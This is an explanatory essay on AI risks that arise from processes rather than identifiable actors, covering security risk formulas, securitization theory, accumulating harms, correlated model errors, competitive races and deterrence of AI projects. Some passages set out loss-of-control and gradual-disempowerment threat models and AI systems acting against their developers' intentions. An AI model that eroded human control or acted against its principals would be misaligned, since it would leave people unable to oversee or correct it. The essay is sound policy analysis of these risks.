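# Governing AI risks that come from processes rather than identifiable actors

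## What a process risk is and why security analysis looks for an actor

Artificial intelligence could contribute to the collapse of a power grid with or without an attacker. A hostile state might use AI to find flaws in the grid's control software and write code that exploits them. Security agencies are used to threats like this, in which an enemy has both the motive and the means to cause a blackout. The government tries to deter the enemy, disrupt the operation or harden the target. Without an attacker, the grid could still fail if dozens of operators had each bought the same AI system to forecast demand and balance supply, because it cost less and usually performed better than what they had. Suppose the system has a fault that shows up only in rare weather. When that weather arrives, the operators all make the same mistake within the hour and the grid goes down. Both cases are hypothetical,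 but the one without an attacker doesn't depend on far-fetched assumptions. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) warned that machine learning can fail unpredictably and cripple the system around it, and listed power plants among the critical systems that were beginning to use it.

A process risk is a risk of serious harm that comes from the combined effect of many actions or system interactions, and that no single party intends or controls. The blackout without an attacker is an example. The term is shorthand, not an established label in the field. It covers small misuses that add up, connected systems that fail together, and competition that reduces caution. Both intent and control must be absent. The company that sold the faulty system did not intend a blackout, and it did not decide that most of the grid should depend on one product, because each operator decided only for itself. If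 a single ministry had made that choice for the whole country, the ministry would have been in control, and the blackout would have been a very large accident rather than an example of a process risk.

### Misuse, accident and structure

People who write about AI risk have mostly divided it into misuse and accidents. In misuse, somebody uses AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, as the hostile state does. In an accident, an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Under this division, the blackout without an attacker is an accident, and the remedy is to find the fault and fix it.

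Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) explain in *Thinking About Risks From AI* why that remedy is incomplete. Classifying a harm as misuse or an accident directs attention to the last step before it, either the person who abused the technology or the machine that went wrong. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethical guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for the culprit. But the causal chain is often much longer. In the grid example, an engineer can repair the fault, but every operator still depends on the same product and remains exposed to its next fault.

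The main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Investigations found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had deliberately switched the emergency brake off. Before these findings, commentators had blamed the car's brittle vision system. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same incentives.

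Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore proposed a third, structural view of risk, which asks how a technology shapes the environment and incentives in which people act, and how that environment shapes what people do with the technology. Their example of the first direction is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it easier to track another state's missiles and submarines, even a defensively minded government might feel pushed to escalate early in a crisis. This could happen without any AI system malfunctioning or taking part in the fighting. The Uber crash illustrates the second direction. They also cite a disputed but prominent reading of the First World War, in which interlocking railway timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, even though the trains ran as designed.

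Analysts of misuse and accidents look for one agent, such as a criminal or a careless engineer, whose better behaviour would have greatly reduced the chance of harm. From the structural perspective, the risk in many situations would stay about the same whatever any one agent did. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. The grid example fits this view fairly well, because an operator who refuses the shared system may spare its own region, but the others still fail together.

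*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, describes structure primarily as a perspective that analysts can also apply to misuse and accidents, and warns against treating structural risk as a third category alongside them. The Uber crash had structural causes and also involved some incompetence. Structural causes combine with malice when language models spread because researchers are rewarded for publishing, and propagandists then use the models. If the categories overlap like this, there is no sensible way to say what share of AI risk is structural, though one can still ask how far incentives contribute to a particular risk. In a later comment under the post, its author even doubted that the abstraction was very useful, since things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or bad incentives, and often through a mixture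 of all three.

The same caution applies to process risk, which does not correspond exactly to any of the three. The Uber crash had structural causes but was not a process risk, because one company controlled the brake. A large volume of petty AI-enabled fraud could be a process risk even though each act is misuse. The term describes how the harm comes about and leaves open who is to blame.

A process with no mastermind can still involve many people who were reckless or negligent. This is easy to overlook because the labels for these risks carry moral overtones. *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the two categories because negligent but unintended harm falls between them. In the discussion of that post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarked that "structural" sounds to him as if no specific person or organisation had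 been in the wrong. A commenter on the *Clarifications* post suggested a finer scale borrowed from law, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident.

### Threat as intent times capability

Security analysts commonly work with two formulas. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), in *Converging Risks* (2026), a report on AI and global security, sets out both:

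Threat = Intent × Capability

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Intent is the will to do harm, and capability is the means to do it. Vulnerability is a weakness through which harm can occur, and consequence is the damage that follows. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) *Risk Lexicon* (2010) also expresses threat and vulnerability as probabilities. Threat is commonly the chance that somebody attempts an attack, which analysts estimate from the adversary's intent and capability, and vulnerability is the chance that an attempted attack succeeds.

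Multiplying intent by capability makes sense for adversaries, because a group that wants to attack but has no means poses little danger, and neither does an ally with a large arsenal. For process risks, the same calculation gives the wrong answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst scores intent, capability and vulnerability from 0 to 1 and measures consequence in millions of people without power. The hostile state has intent 0.5 and capability 0.8, so the threat is 0.4. With a vulnerability of 0.5 and 10 million people affected, the risk is 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 2. The shared faulty system has intent 0, so the threat is 0 × 0.8 = 0 and the risk is 0 × 0.5 × 10 = 0. The risk would still be 0 if vulnerability were 1 and 60 million people lost power.

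The zero also distorts spending. Halving the grid's vulnerability cuts the hostile state's risk score from 2 to 1, so the work has a measurable benefit. Without an attacker, the same work leaves the calculated risk at zero. A planner who followed the formula strictly would pay to diversify the operators' software only if an enemy were interested in it.

FAS presents the risk formula as a heuristic, "not a literal equation", because its three factors influence one another. Adversaries adapt, defences shift the weak points, and consequences shape what actors do next. FAS illustrates the formula with polio, which it describes as having once posed a high threat. Read literally, the threat formula would score polio at zero, because a virus has no intent. On AI, FAS says that emergence, opacity and the interaction of many systems may produce risks "difficult to attribute to any single component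 or actor", whereas traditional models typically assume a source that somebody can trace and target. Its analysis still includes actors, because the people and institutions that build, deploy and govern AI matter whether or not any of them is an enemy.

Some official definitions of threat are also looser than the formulas. The DHS lexicon's definition, repeated in *Definitions* by the US emergency agency FEMA, includes any "natural or manmade occurrence, individual, entity, or action" that could do harm. Guidance from the US standards body NIST, as outlined in ICANN's *NIST SP800-30 Risk Assessment Methodology*, allows for both adversarial and non-adversarial sources. Australia's definition, in a collection published by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, is much closer to the formula and requires a source of harm that is deliberate or has intent to do harm. Security analysts therefore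 habitually look for an enemy, but the field does not require them to.

DHS even shows how to include a risk that has no actor. In a worked example with made-up figures, the chance of an attempted attack on a system is 0.05, the chance that the guards fail to stop it is 0.1, and the chance that the security equipment fails is 0.3, so the probability of a successful attack is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0015. A natural disaster, with probability 0.2, has a separate branch, and the total probability of damage is 0.2012. If the chance of attack were zero, the probability of damage would still be 0.2. An analyst could add a branch for the shared faulty system in the same way.

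This partly solves the problem of the zero, but someone still has to supply a probability for the new branch. For natural hazards, analysts typically estimate it from the frequency of past events, but a grid that has only recently come to depend on a common AI system has no long record to draw on. DHS also has a class of "non-adaptive" risks, natural and technological, whose physical characteristics do not change in response to countermeasures. Process risks fit that class badly because operators, developers and users do respond to new rules, sometimes by finding ways around them, although none of them is trying to bring the grid down.

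In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) criticised the formula as US authorities used it to set priorities for protecting infrastructure from terrorists. He argued that it omits correlations among its factors, that the resulting risks cannot simply be added together, that its scores cannot guide the best allocation of defences, and that its inputs are subjective and ambiguous. He also objected to assigning probabilities to the actions of intelligent attackers, who watch the defender and change their plans.

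The complaints about correlation and addition matter most for process risks. The DHS example treats the guards and the equipment as failing independently. Suppose instead that both rely on the same AI system, and that the equipment fails whenever the guards do. The chance that both fail is then 0.1 instead of 0.03, and the chance of a successful attack more than triples, from 0.0015 to 0.005, even though no single component has become less reliable. The petty fraud example shows the problem with addition. An analyst who scores each fraudster's intent to wreck public trust in online payments gets zero. Scoring the intent to steal a little money instead produces a long list of small risks, and by Cox's argument their sum need not equal the risk from all of them together.

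Cox's preferred replacement doesn't help with process risks, because it relies on an attacker even more heavily than the formula does. He recommends models in which the defender chooses a defence by predicting the attacker's best response to each option, and a process risk has no attacker whose response could be predicted.

### How an issue becomes a security matter

The formulas are tools for estimating danger. Whether a government then handles an issue through its security apparatus is a political question. Scholars of international relations use the term "securitization" for the process by which an issue comes to be accepted as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. Ole Wæver coined the term in the early 1990s and developed the concept with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde.

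Securitization has several parts, which the power grid can illustrate. Somebody with authority makes the claim, say an energy minister who tells parliament that the grid's dependence on a single AI system could bring the country to a halt. The thing she wants to protect, here the state and its population, is the referent object. The danger she describes is the existential threat. She asks for exceptional measures, such as emergency powers to order operators off the system without the usual consultation. Her audience may be parliament, the public or the civil service. If the audience rejects the claim, she has made a securitizing move, but the issue remains ordinary politics.

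On this theory, a danger becomes a security issue when the audience accepts it as one, and its size alone does not decide this. Zwitter and de Wilde compared road deaths, about 150,000 a year across 56 countries, with deaths from terrorism, which averaged 5,312 a year worldwide between 1994 and 2004. Governments put terrorism at the top of their security agendas and leave traffic to ordinary regulation. Road deaths somewhat resemble a process risk, because the heavy toll comes from a great many separate acts with no enemy behind them.

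"Threat" has a wider meaning in this theory than in the formulas. An existential threat need not involve intent, and governments have declared climate emergencies without naming an enemy. A process risk can therefore score zero on a literal reading of Threat = Intent × Capability, and a government could still securitize it.

People disagree about whether governments should treat process risks as security threats. Some think security policy should deal only with adversaries and leave process risks to regulators, engineers and ordinary politics. Others reply that a harmful process can endanger survival as surely as an enemy can. They would securitize it, if necessary with humanity as the thing to be protected, which scholars call macrosecuritization. A third group would reduce vulnerability instead of looking for a threat, by managing the conditions that make harm possible over the long term.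 Olaf Corry calls this approach riskification. A fourth group argues that the process does have identifiable participants, and that the law should make the organisations that build, sell and deploy AI answer for their part in it.

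## How AI can cause large harm without a single culprit

Accumulation, joint failure and competition produce harm in different ways, and the evidence is much stronger for some parts of this account than for others. The calculations below use invented numbers to illustrate each mechanism and are not forecasts.

### Small harms that accumulate

Existential risks are risks of human extinction, or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. Writers on AI usually picture such a catastrophe as a sudden event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis. She illustrates it with a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent system, told to make paperclips, seizes the world's resources to make more of them.

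Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that many smaller disruptions build up over time and weaken society's ability to recover, until some triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Many ordinary AI systems each disturb a part of society, and the disturbances make one another worse, whereas in the decisive case the damage comes from one system that can reach almost everything.

Kasirzadeh sets her example in 2040 and calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, fabricated video and propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals routinely break into household devices, and people censor themselves because they assume somebody is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack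 blacks out power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too absorbed by crises at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

In the scenario, someone launches the cyberattack deliberately, and some of the earlier harm is also deliberate. But the attackers did not create most of the fragility that turned a blackout into a collapse, and a severe storm might have set off much the same sequence. Nick Bostrom has described a related vulnerability, in which a great many people each have a reason to do a little damage.

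To illustrate accumulation, treat the damage to a society as a stock. In each period new harms add 2 units, and institutions repair 10% of the damage left from the period before:

Damage this period = 0.9 × damage last period + 2

Starting from zero, damage is 2 after the first period, 3.8 after the second and 5.4 after the third. Its growth slows because repairs increase with damage, and it tends towards 20, where repairing 10% removes the 2 units that each period adds. Suppose the society breaks down once damage passes 15. Damage is 14.9 after period 13 and 15.4 after period 14. Period 14 adds no more harm than period 1 did, so an investigator who looked for something unusual just before the breakdown would find nothing.

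In this model, the long-run level of damage equals the amount added each period divided by the repair rate. If institutions repaired 15% of the damage each period instead of 10%, it would level off at about 13.3 and never reach the threshold of 15. If they repaired only 5%, it would rise toward 40 and pass the threshold in period 10. Kasirzadeh expects repair to weaken because she thinks accumulating damage reduces a society's capacity to correct itself. Her triggering event can be modeled as a single shock of 3 extra units, which would bring total damage to only 5 in period 1 but to 16 in period 10.

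The arithmetic shows little more than that the idea is coherent. Nobody knows the real repair rate or threshold, or whether it makes sense to add lost jobs and lost trust into one total. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still have to build dynamic models of these feedback effects and validate them against historical data and experiments.

She also answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how fast a crisis in one region can become global. This supports the claim that damage would spread, but it is much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most of the disruption from the pandemic passed.

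*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) proposes that existing AI can make a catastrophe from another source more likely, or weaken our ability to respond to one. This is a more modest claim than saying that the accumulated harm could bring down civilisation by itself, and it is easier to defend because the harm only has to leave governments less able to handle a war or a pandemic.

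### Systems that fail together

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory in the 1980s to explain disasters in which no single component had failed badly enough to account for the result. He pointed to two features of these systems, complex interaction and tight coupling. Complex interaction means parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means there is little slack, so one step quickly follows another and nobody has time to stop or improvise. As Chin (2025) explains in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, minor failures in such a system can combine into a catastrophe even if each component appears to work as intended. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, although they may be rare.

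The danger comes from combining complexity with a lack of slack. If a complex system has plenty of slack, operators have time to work out what is going wrong. A simple system with no slack fails quickly, but in ways that engineers can foresee. A power grid run with AI could be both complex and short of slack, because the operators' forecasting systems might react to one another's decisions in ways that nobody had tested, and supply has to match demand from moment to moment.

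*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies research on industrial disasters to AI, contrasts this way of thinking with the older "Swiss cheese" model, in which each layer of defence has holes in random places and an accident happens when the holes line up. If the holes were random, another layer would always help. But if they depend on the structure of the system, the new layer may have the same hole as the old ones, and it can be better to redesign the system so that the hazard never arises.

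Shared weaknesses are easy to overlook because they can leave the average number of failures unchanged. Suppose 1,000 firms each use a different AI model, and each model has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, independently of the others. On average, 10 firms fail each day, and the chance that more than 30 fail on the same day is less than one in a million. If all 1,000 firms instead use the same model, also with a 1% chance of failing, the average is still 10 failures a day, but every firm fails at once on about one day in 100 and none fail on the other days. A regulator who inspected the firms one at a time would find the same 1% risk in both cases.

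Most real industries would fall somewhere in between, but even a weak connection between failures matters when there are many firms. Suppose the failures of any two firms had a correlation of 0.1, where 0 means no association and 1 means they always fail together. The average would stay at 10 failures a day, but the standard deviation, which measures how much the daily number varies, would rise from about 3 to about 32.

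Failures can also spread from one firm to the next. If each failure causes R further failures on average, the first one causes R more, those cause R × R, and so on. For R below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

At R = 0.5 the total is 2, and at R = 0.9 it is 10. Raising R to 0.95 doubles the total to 20. Once R reaches 1, the sum has no finite limit, and failures could continue until somebody stopped them or no firms were left to fail. Shared weaknesses make cascades worse because they can start failures at several firms at once. If a common fault brought down ten firms at once and R was 0.9, the expected total would be 100.

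There is good evidence that different AI models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after the analysis accounted for shared companies and architectures. An operator who switches to a better model from a rival supplier may therefore gain less protection from shared errors than expected.

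Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would probably attract people too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions, whereas earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human figures come from different forecasting exercises, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

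Consulting several models does not necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong tended to agree with one another and could outvote those that were right.

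Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market to study the possible effects of such agreement. Each firm picked a language model at random, used it to rank real résumés for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably weak candidates whom most recruiters would have rejected, so errors don't explain the whole gap. Still, an applicant whom the models wrongly ranked low would have had trouble getting an interview at any firm.

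None of this measures outages in power grids or banks. The models also didn't act on one another's output, so the experiments show common failure but not cascades. Kasirzadeh and *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, both take their examples of cascades from older systems such as automated trading, which contributed to the 2010 "flash crash" in US shares.

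Some recent work on AI safety recognises harm from many interacting agents as a separate problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) puts structural risks in their own category. It considers them much harder for an AI developer to address because they often require new norms or institutions. It therefore concentrates on misuse and on systems that knowingly act against their developers' intentions. A cascade would fit the structural category well, but that doesn't show how likely one is.

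### Competition that reduces caution

The third mechanism does not need a technical fault. In this illustration, two AI developers, A and B, each decide whether to test a new system thoroughly or release it early. The numbers represent how good each outcome is for each developer, including the risks to its own business.

| | B stays cautious | B cuts caution |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays cautious** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
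| **A cuts caution** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by cutting caution whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B stays cautious, and 2 instead of 1 if B cuts caution too. B faces the same choice, so both cut caution and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had stayed cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out the public, who may bear most of the risk but have no say in either decision.

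The result depends on the payoffs. If a regulator imposed a penalty worth 1.5 on any developer that cut caution, the payoffs from doing so would fall from 4 and 2 to 2.5 and 0.5, and both developers would stay cautious. Rivals who face the same choice repeatedly may also restrain each other without a regulator, provided each can see what the other does and values future cooperation. Developers are most likely to cut caution when rivals can't easily observe it and a single win is very valuable, which may well be true of a race to build much more capable AI.

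Kilian (2024) emphasises in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* that such races reinforce themselves. Companies that fear falling behind release systems sooner and may cut corners on safety. Governments worried about national security invest more in AI, which intensifies the commercial race. Kilian's main example is the rivalry between the United States and China. China's policy of removing barriers between civilian and military research increased Western distrust, and the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips. Those restrictions encouraged a black market and sped up China's efforts to make its own chips. Distrust is especially damaging because rivals who face each other repeatedly can keep each other cautious only if each expects the other to hold back.

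People inside a company may not notice that it is becoming less cautious. This can happen through "normalisation of deviance", the gradual acceptance of departures from good practice, often because nothing has gone wrong yet. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) compares AI development with three historical technological disasters and argues that organisations can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, without negligence or malice. If this is right, having a safety department is weaker evidence of a company's caution than it may seem. But the argument relies on historical analogy, and AI companies may differ from the organisations in those disasters.

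Critch and Russell sort risks by who is accountable for them, and their first type is "diffusion of responsibility", where no single group is primarily accountable for creating or using the technology. In their fictional example, the "production web", competing firms sell software that helps managers make decisions, and managers gradually let it do their jobs. Companies that insist on human workers cannot match the prices of automated rivals, so they automate or close. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another because it is faster. Eventually they can supply themselves with everything they need and have no commercial reason to protect human well-being. By the time people agree that the companies are harmful, everyone depends on them for basic goods, although no one chose this outcome.

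In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) turn a similar story into a general argument. In their account, economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens' work has reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, and employers depend on workers who can strike.

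If AI replaces human work and judgement, this dependence weakens. Companies hand decisions to AI because their competitors have, and states do the same because they fear falling behind. This can happen without any AI system seizing power or disobeying its instructions. Each decision may make sense on its own, and the economy may grow quickly while human influence declines. In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but have little say over the future. In the extreme one, they can no longer secure land, energy or other basic necessities, which Kulveit and colleagues think could plausibly end in extinction.

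Kulveit and colleagues also explain why relying on one part of society to fix problems in another might fail. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone from taxes on AI profits. Citizens' incomes are safe for the moment, but the political danger has grown because they depend on the state's payments and the state no longer depends on their work. Companies that profit from automation would also have growing resources to influence politics and public opinion.

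There is fairly good evidence that competition can affect safety decisions. The incentives are well understood, and the Uber engineers' case shows that pressure to compare well with rivals can influence such a decision. It is much harder to establish how much rivalry has reduced caution among AI developers, because nobody can observe how they would have behaved without it. Kilian's account of the United States and China has the same problem, since both governments had other reasons to want their own advanced industries.

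Gradual disempowerment is more speculative. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines automated narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex roles, whereas AI may compete with people in nearly all cognitive work. They also note that labour's share of US national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century, which a sceptic could take as a sign that people find new work whenever machines take over the old. Their argument depends heavily on how completely AI can replace people, and we cannot judge that from a century of narrower automation.

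### Would societies notice and correct the harm?

Slow harm gives people time to object. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would limit the damage. In their scenarios, he says, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, but past resistance to new technology suggests otherwise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise. Jedlička also thinks a single worldwide decline is unlikely, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions and he expects their paths to diverge.

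Regulators have dealt with slow, dispersed harm before. Critch and Russell give the example of lead in food. The amount in any one meal is imperceptible, but lead builds up in the body and damages mental health. Food regulation now prevents this. The accumulation model represents this kind of correction as a higher repair rate. Damage in the model first exceeds 10 in period 7. If people noticed then, they could avoid the breakdown by raising the repair rate from 10% to 15%, as long as the change took effect by period 14.

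Jedlička somewhat overstates his case. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but worries that a society may cross a point beyond which they no longer contain the damage. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the harm and coordinate against it, and answer that they might not manage to, because the process that causes the harm also weakens the means of resisting it. Strikes lose their force when employers can do without workers, and a state with advanced AI surveillance could break up protests before they had any effect. The machine-breakers are a mixed precedent, since Jedlička himself says their direct impact was often short-lived. He also doesn't promise a peaceful correction, since he thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself provoke major social conflict.

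The objection is strongest against accumulation, where visible damage can build up for years before a breakdown. It is weaker against a shared fault. In the example of the 1,000 firms, 99 days out of 100 pass without a failure, so there may be no small harms to alert anyone. Competition poses a different problem. The two developers in the payoff table fully understand their situation but still cut caution, because neither can change the outcome alone.

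## The case for reserving security policy for adversaries

If a government expected a hostile state to attack its power grid, its intelligence officers could find out what the enemy was planning, its police and customs could intercept the tools the enemy needed, and it could threaten to retaliate. None of this would help against the blackout without an attacker, because nobody has planned it, the faulty forecasting system is a legal product that the operators bought openly, and there is no one to retaliate against.

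Some people conclude that security policy should deal only with adversaries. They can accept that process risks are serious, but they argue that spies and soldiers are the wrong people to deal with them, and that engineers, regulators and legislators can do more about the grid's dependence on one product.

### Why security tools need someone to act on

Deterrence works by making an action too costly for whoever is deciding whether to take it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous project would bring a state a benefit of 10 if it succeeded and would cost 4 either way. A rival threatens to sabotage the project, and s is the chance that the sabotage would work:

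Expected gain = 10 × (1 − s) − 4

Without the threat, the state expects to gain 6. Once s rises above 0.6, it expects to lose, and a government that weighs gains against losses will drop the project. The threat works because a single government would receive the benefit and suffer the loss, and can cancel the project. Nobody is in that position in the grid example, where each operator controls only its own small share of the danger.

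The operators do have intentions, and a government can influence them. It could fine any operator that relied too heavily on the same software as its neighbours, much as a penalty kept both AI developers cautious in the earlier payoff table. But fines are a regulator's tool that works through published rules and doesn't require secrecy or an enemy, which is a good reason to leave the job to the energy regulator.

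The political scientist Walt (1991) made a related argument about the meaning of "security". *The Renaissance of Security Studies* defined the field as the study of the threat, use and control of military force. Other scholars wanted to add poverty, AIDS, environmental hazards and drug abuse. Walt agreed that non-military dangers can threaten states and deserve sustained attention, but he objected that the same logic would make pollution, child abuse and recessions security issues too. He thought such a broad definition would destroy the field's intellectual coherence and make it harder to devise solutions to any of these problems.

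That argument leads easily to one about priorities. If every grave harm is a security matter, the label no longer helps a government decide what to do first. Walt does not quite say this, but the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) comes close in the foreword to its Annual Threat Assessment, its yearly public report on dangers facing the country. There it warns against thinking that every problem in the world directly threatens the United States or matters equally, and calls for prudent priorities.

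Both arguments have limits. Walt was writing about what scholars should study. A common subject helps an academic field, but a government can't ignore a danger just because it falls outside that field. A narrower definition of security also doesn't set priorities by itself. A minister who considers only adversaries must still choose between missiles and ransomware, and programs to address the excluded risks still compete for the same public money.

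Walt's own history of his field also shows what analysts can miss when they start by assuming an enemy. Early deterrence theorists took a hostile Soviet Union for granted and worked on how to make threats of retaliation credible. They paid little attention to why an opponent would want to challenge the status quo. Warnings about "conflict spirals", in which each side's precautions alarm the other, came mostly from peace researchers rather than from these strategists. Such spirals are closely related to the competition that makes AI developers less cautious.

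### How adversary-centred policy treats AI

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress created to advise it on AI and national security, published its final report in 2021. One chapter, *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, defines a threat as an adversary's capability paired with a vulnerability that can lead to harm. It lists five threats that others have used or will soon use against the United States: AI-generated propaganda, the harvesting of personal data, faster cyberattacks, attacks on AI systems themselves, and AI-enabled biotechnology. All five involve an adversary or a foreign competitor.

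The commission does discuss weaknesses that no enemy created. Americans depend on digital systems in every part of life, companies trade personal data widely, and old infrastructure and medical devices remain open to attack. But these weaknesses matter to the commission because an adversary could exploit them, and its remedies reflect that. For example, it recommends "red teams", groups of testers who try to break the government's AI systems as an attacker would. Such a team might find many ways to fool the grid's forecasting software but never test it against a rare storm, because no attacker could cause one.

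The U.S. Intelligence Community treats AI mainly as a contest with other powers. It says China is the most capable competitor and aims to displace the United States as the AI leader by 2030. It also says that humans must keep control of the machines, and that military and intelligence uses need careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy". Its discussion of AI does not mention failures that spread through connected systems or small misuses that add up.

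The assessment also focuses on the coming year, which would exclude many slow processes even if an adversary were behind them. If each period in the earlier model of accumulating damage lasted a year, analysts looking one year ahead would first forecast the breakdown in year 13, leaving only a year to prevent it.

Looking only for adversaries does not settle which AI dangers deserve attention, since the US intelligence agencies and the commission both started from adversaries and chose differently. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) pointed out that the agencies' assessment skips disinformation. The agencies list disinformation among Russia's tools but leave it out of their section on AI. Five years earlier, the commission had put AI-generated propaganda first on its list.

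The American agencies also do not limit themselves to adversaries when the subject isn't AI. They mention the accidental release of pathogens and the spread of Ebola and mpox. They list migration among their top concerns for US security, alongside terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, while stating that most of it is economic. Criminal gangs profit from migration, but the overall movement results from many people separately deciding to look for a better life, and most of them intend no harm. If the agencies can include migration, the lack of an adversary cannot by itself explain why they leave out process risks from AI. A strict defender of the adversary-only position would have to exclude migration too.

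### Deterring a dangerous AI project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the most developed application of deterrence to AI. Superintelligence here means AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper predicts that rival states will hold one another back through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an analogue of nuclear mutual assured destruction.

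The argument starts from the claim that a state racing to build superintelligence endangers its rivals, because it may gain overwhelming power over them if it keeps control of the system, and the system may threaten everyone if it doesn't. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project and the means to do it. They could spy on the developers, tamper with the system's training, hack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Burying a data centre would offer limited protection, since construction could take three to five times as long and the project would remain exposed to hackers and disloyal staff. A state that understands this expects its rivals to disable the project, so it holds back.

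Part of this argument concerns a racing state accidentally losing control of its AI system. Deterrence can reduce this risk even when nobody is malicious, but only if rivals can find the project and its owner, a state or developer, can stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues consider terrorists and other rogue actors too unpredictable to deter, so they would keep advanced chips and dangerous AI models out of their hands. In the threat formula's terms, deterrence targets the intent of great powers, while these restrictions limit the capability of everyone else.

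*Superintelligence Strategy* also includes "Erosion of Control" among the threats to national security, although it is a process risk with no identifiable actor behind it. This risk is very close to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and it ends with people unable to switch AI systems off without losing their livelihoods.

For this danger, however, Hendrycks and colleagues propose "competitiveness" rather than deterrence, with two specific measures. AI forecasts would help leaders see the likely consequences of their decisions, and the law would require AI agents to be loyal to the people they work for and keep them reasonably informed. Forecasts might reveal the danger early. The duty of loyalty seems less likely to help, because every AI agent could serve its own company faithfully while the companies together became unable to manage without AI. Because competition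 drives the erosion, the wider competitiveness programme might even speed it up by calling for rapid, if prudent, adoption of AI in the economy and the armed forces.

*Superintelligence Strategy* therefore partly supports the adversary-only position. For a danger with no one to deter, it turns to law and better decision-making, as the position would predict, but it still calls that danger a threat to national security.

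### Keeping process risks in ordinary politics

Other writers reach the same conclusion because they worry about what security policy would do to politics. In *The Case Against Linking Environmental Degradation and National Security* (1990), the political scientist Daniel Deudney responded to some environmentalists' hope that the language of national security would bring their cause the urgency and money that governments give to defence. He argued that national-security thinking had developed around organised violence, which has little in common with environmental decline. Unlike violence between states, pollution is mostly an unintended side effect of activities such as farming or driving. Much of it also comes from a country's own citizens, whereas the enemy in a war is usually foreign.

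He also thought that the institutions were badly suited to the work. Military organisations tend to be secretive and centralised, but environmental protection depends on millions of people changing what they do every day. Appeals to national security could stir up nationalism, when many environmental problems require countries to cooperate. He also doubted that environmental decline would often cause wars between states, which would have been the most direct reason to involve the armed forces.

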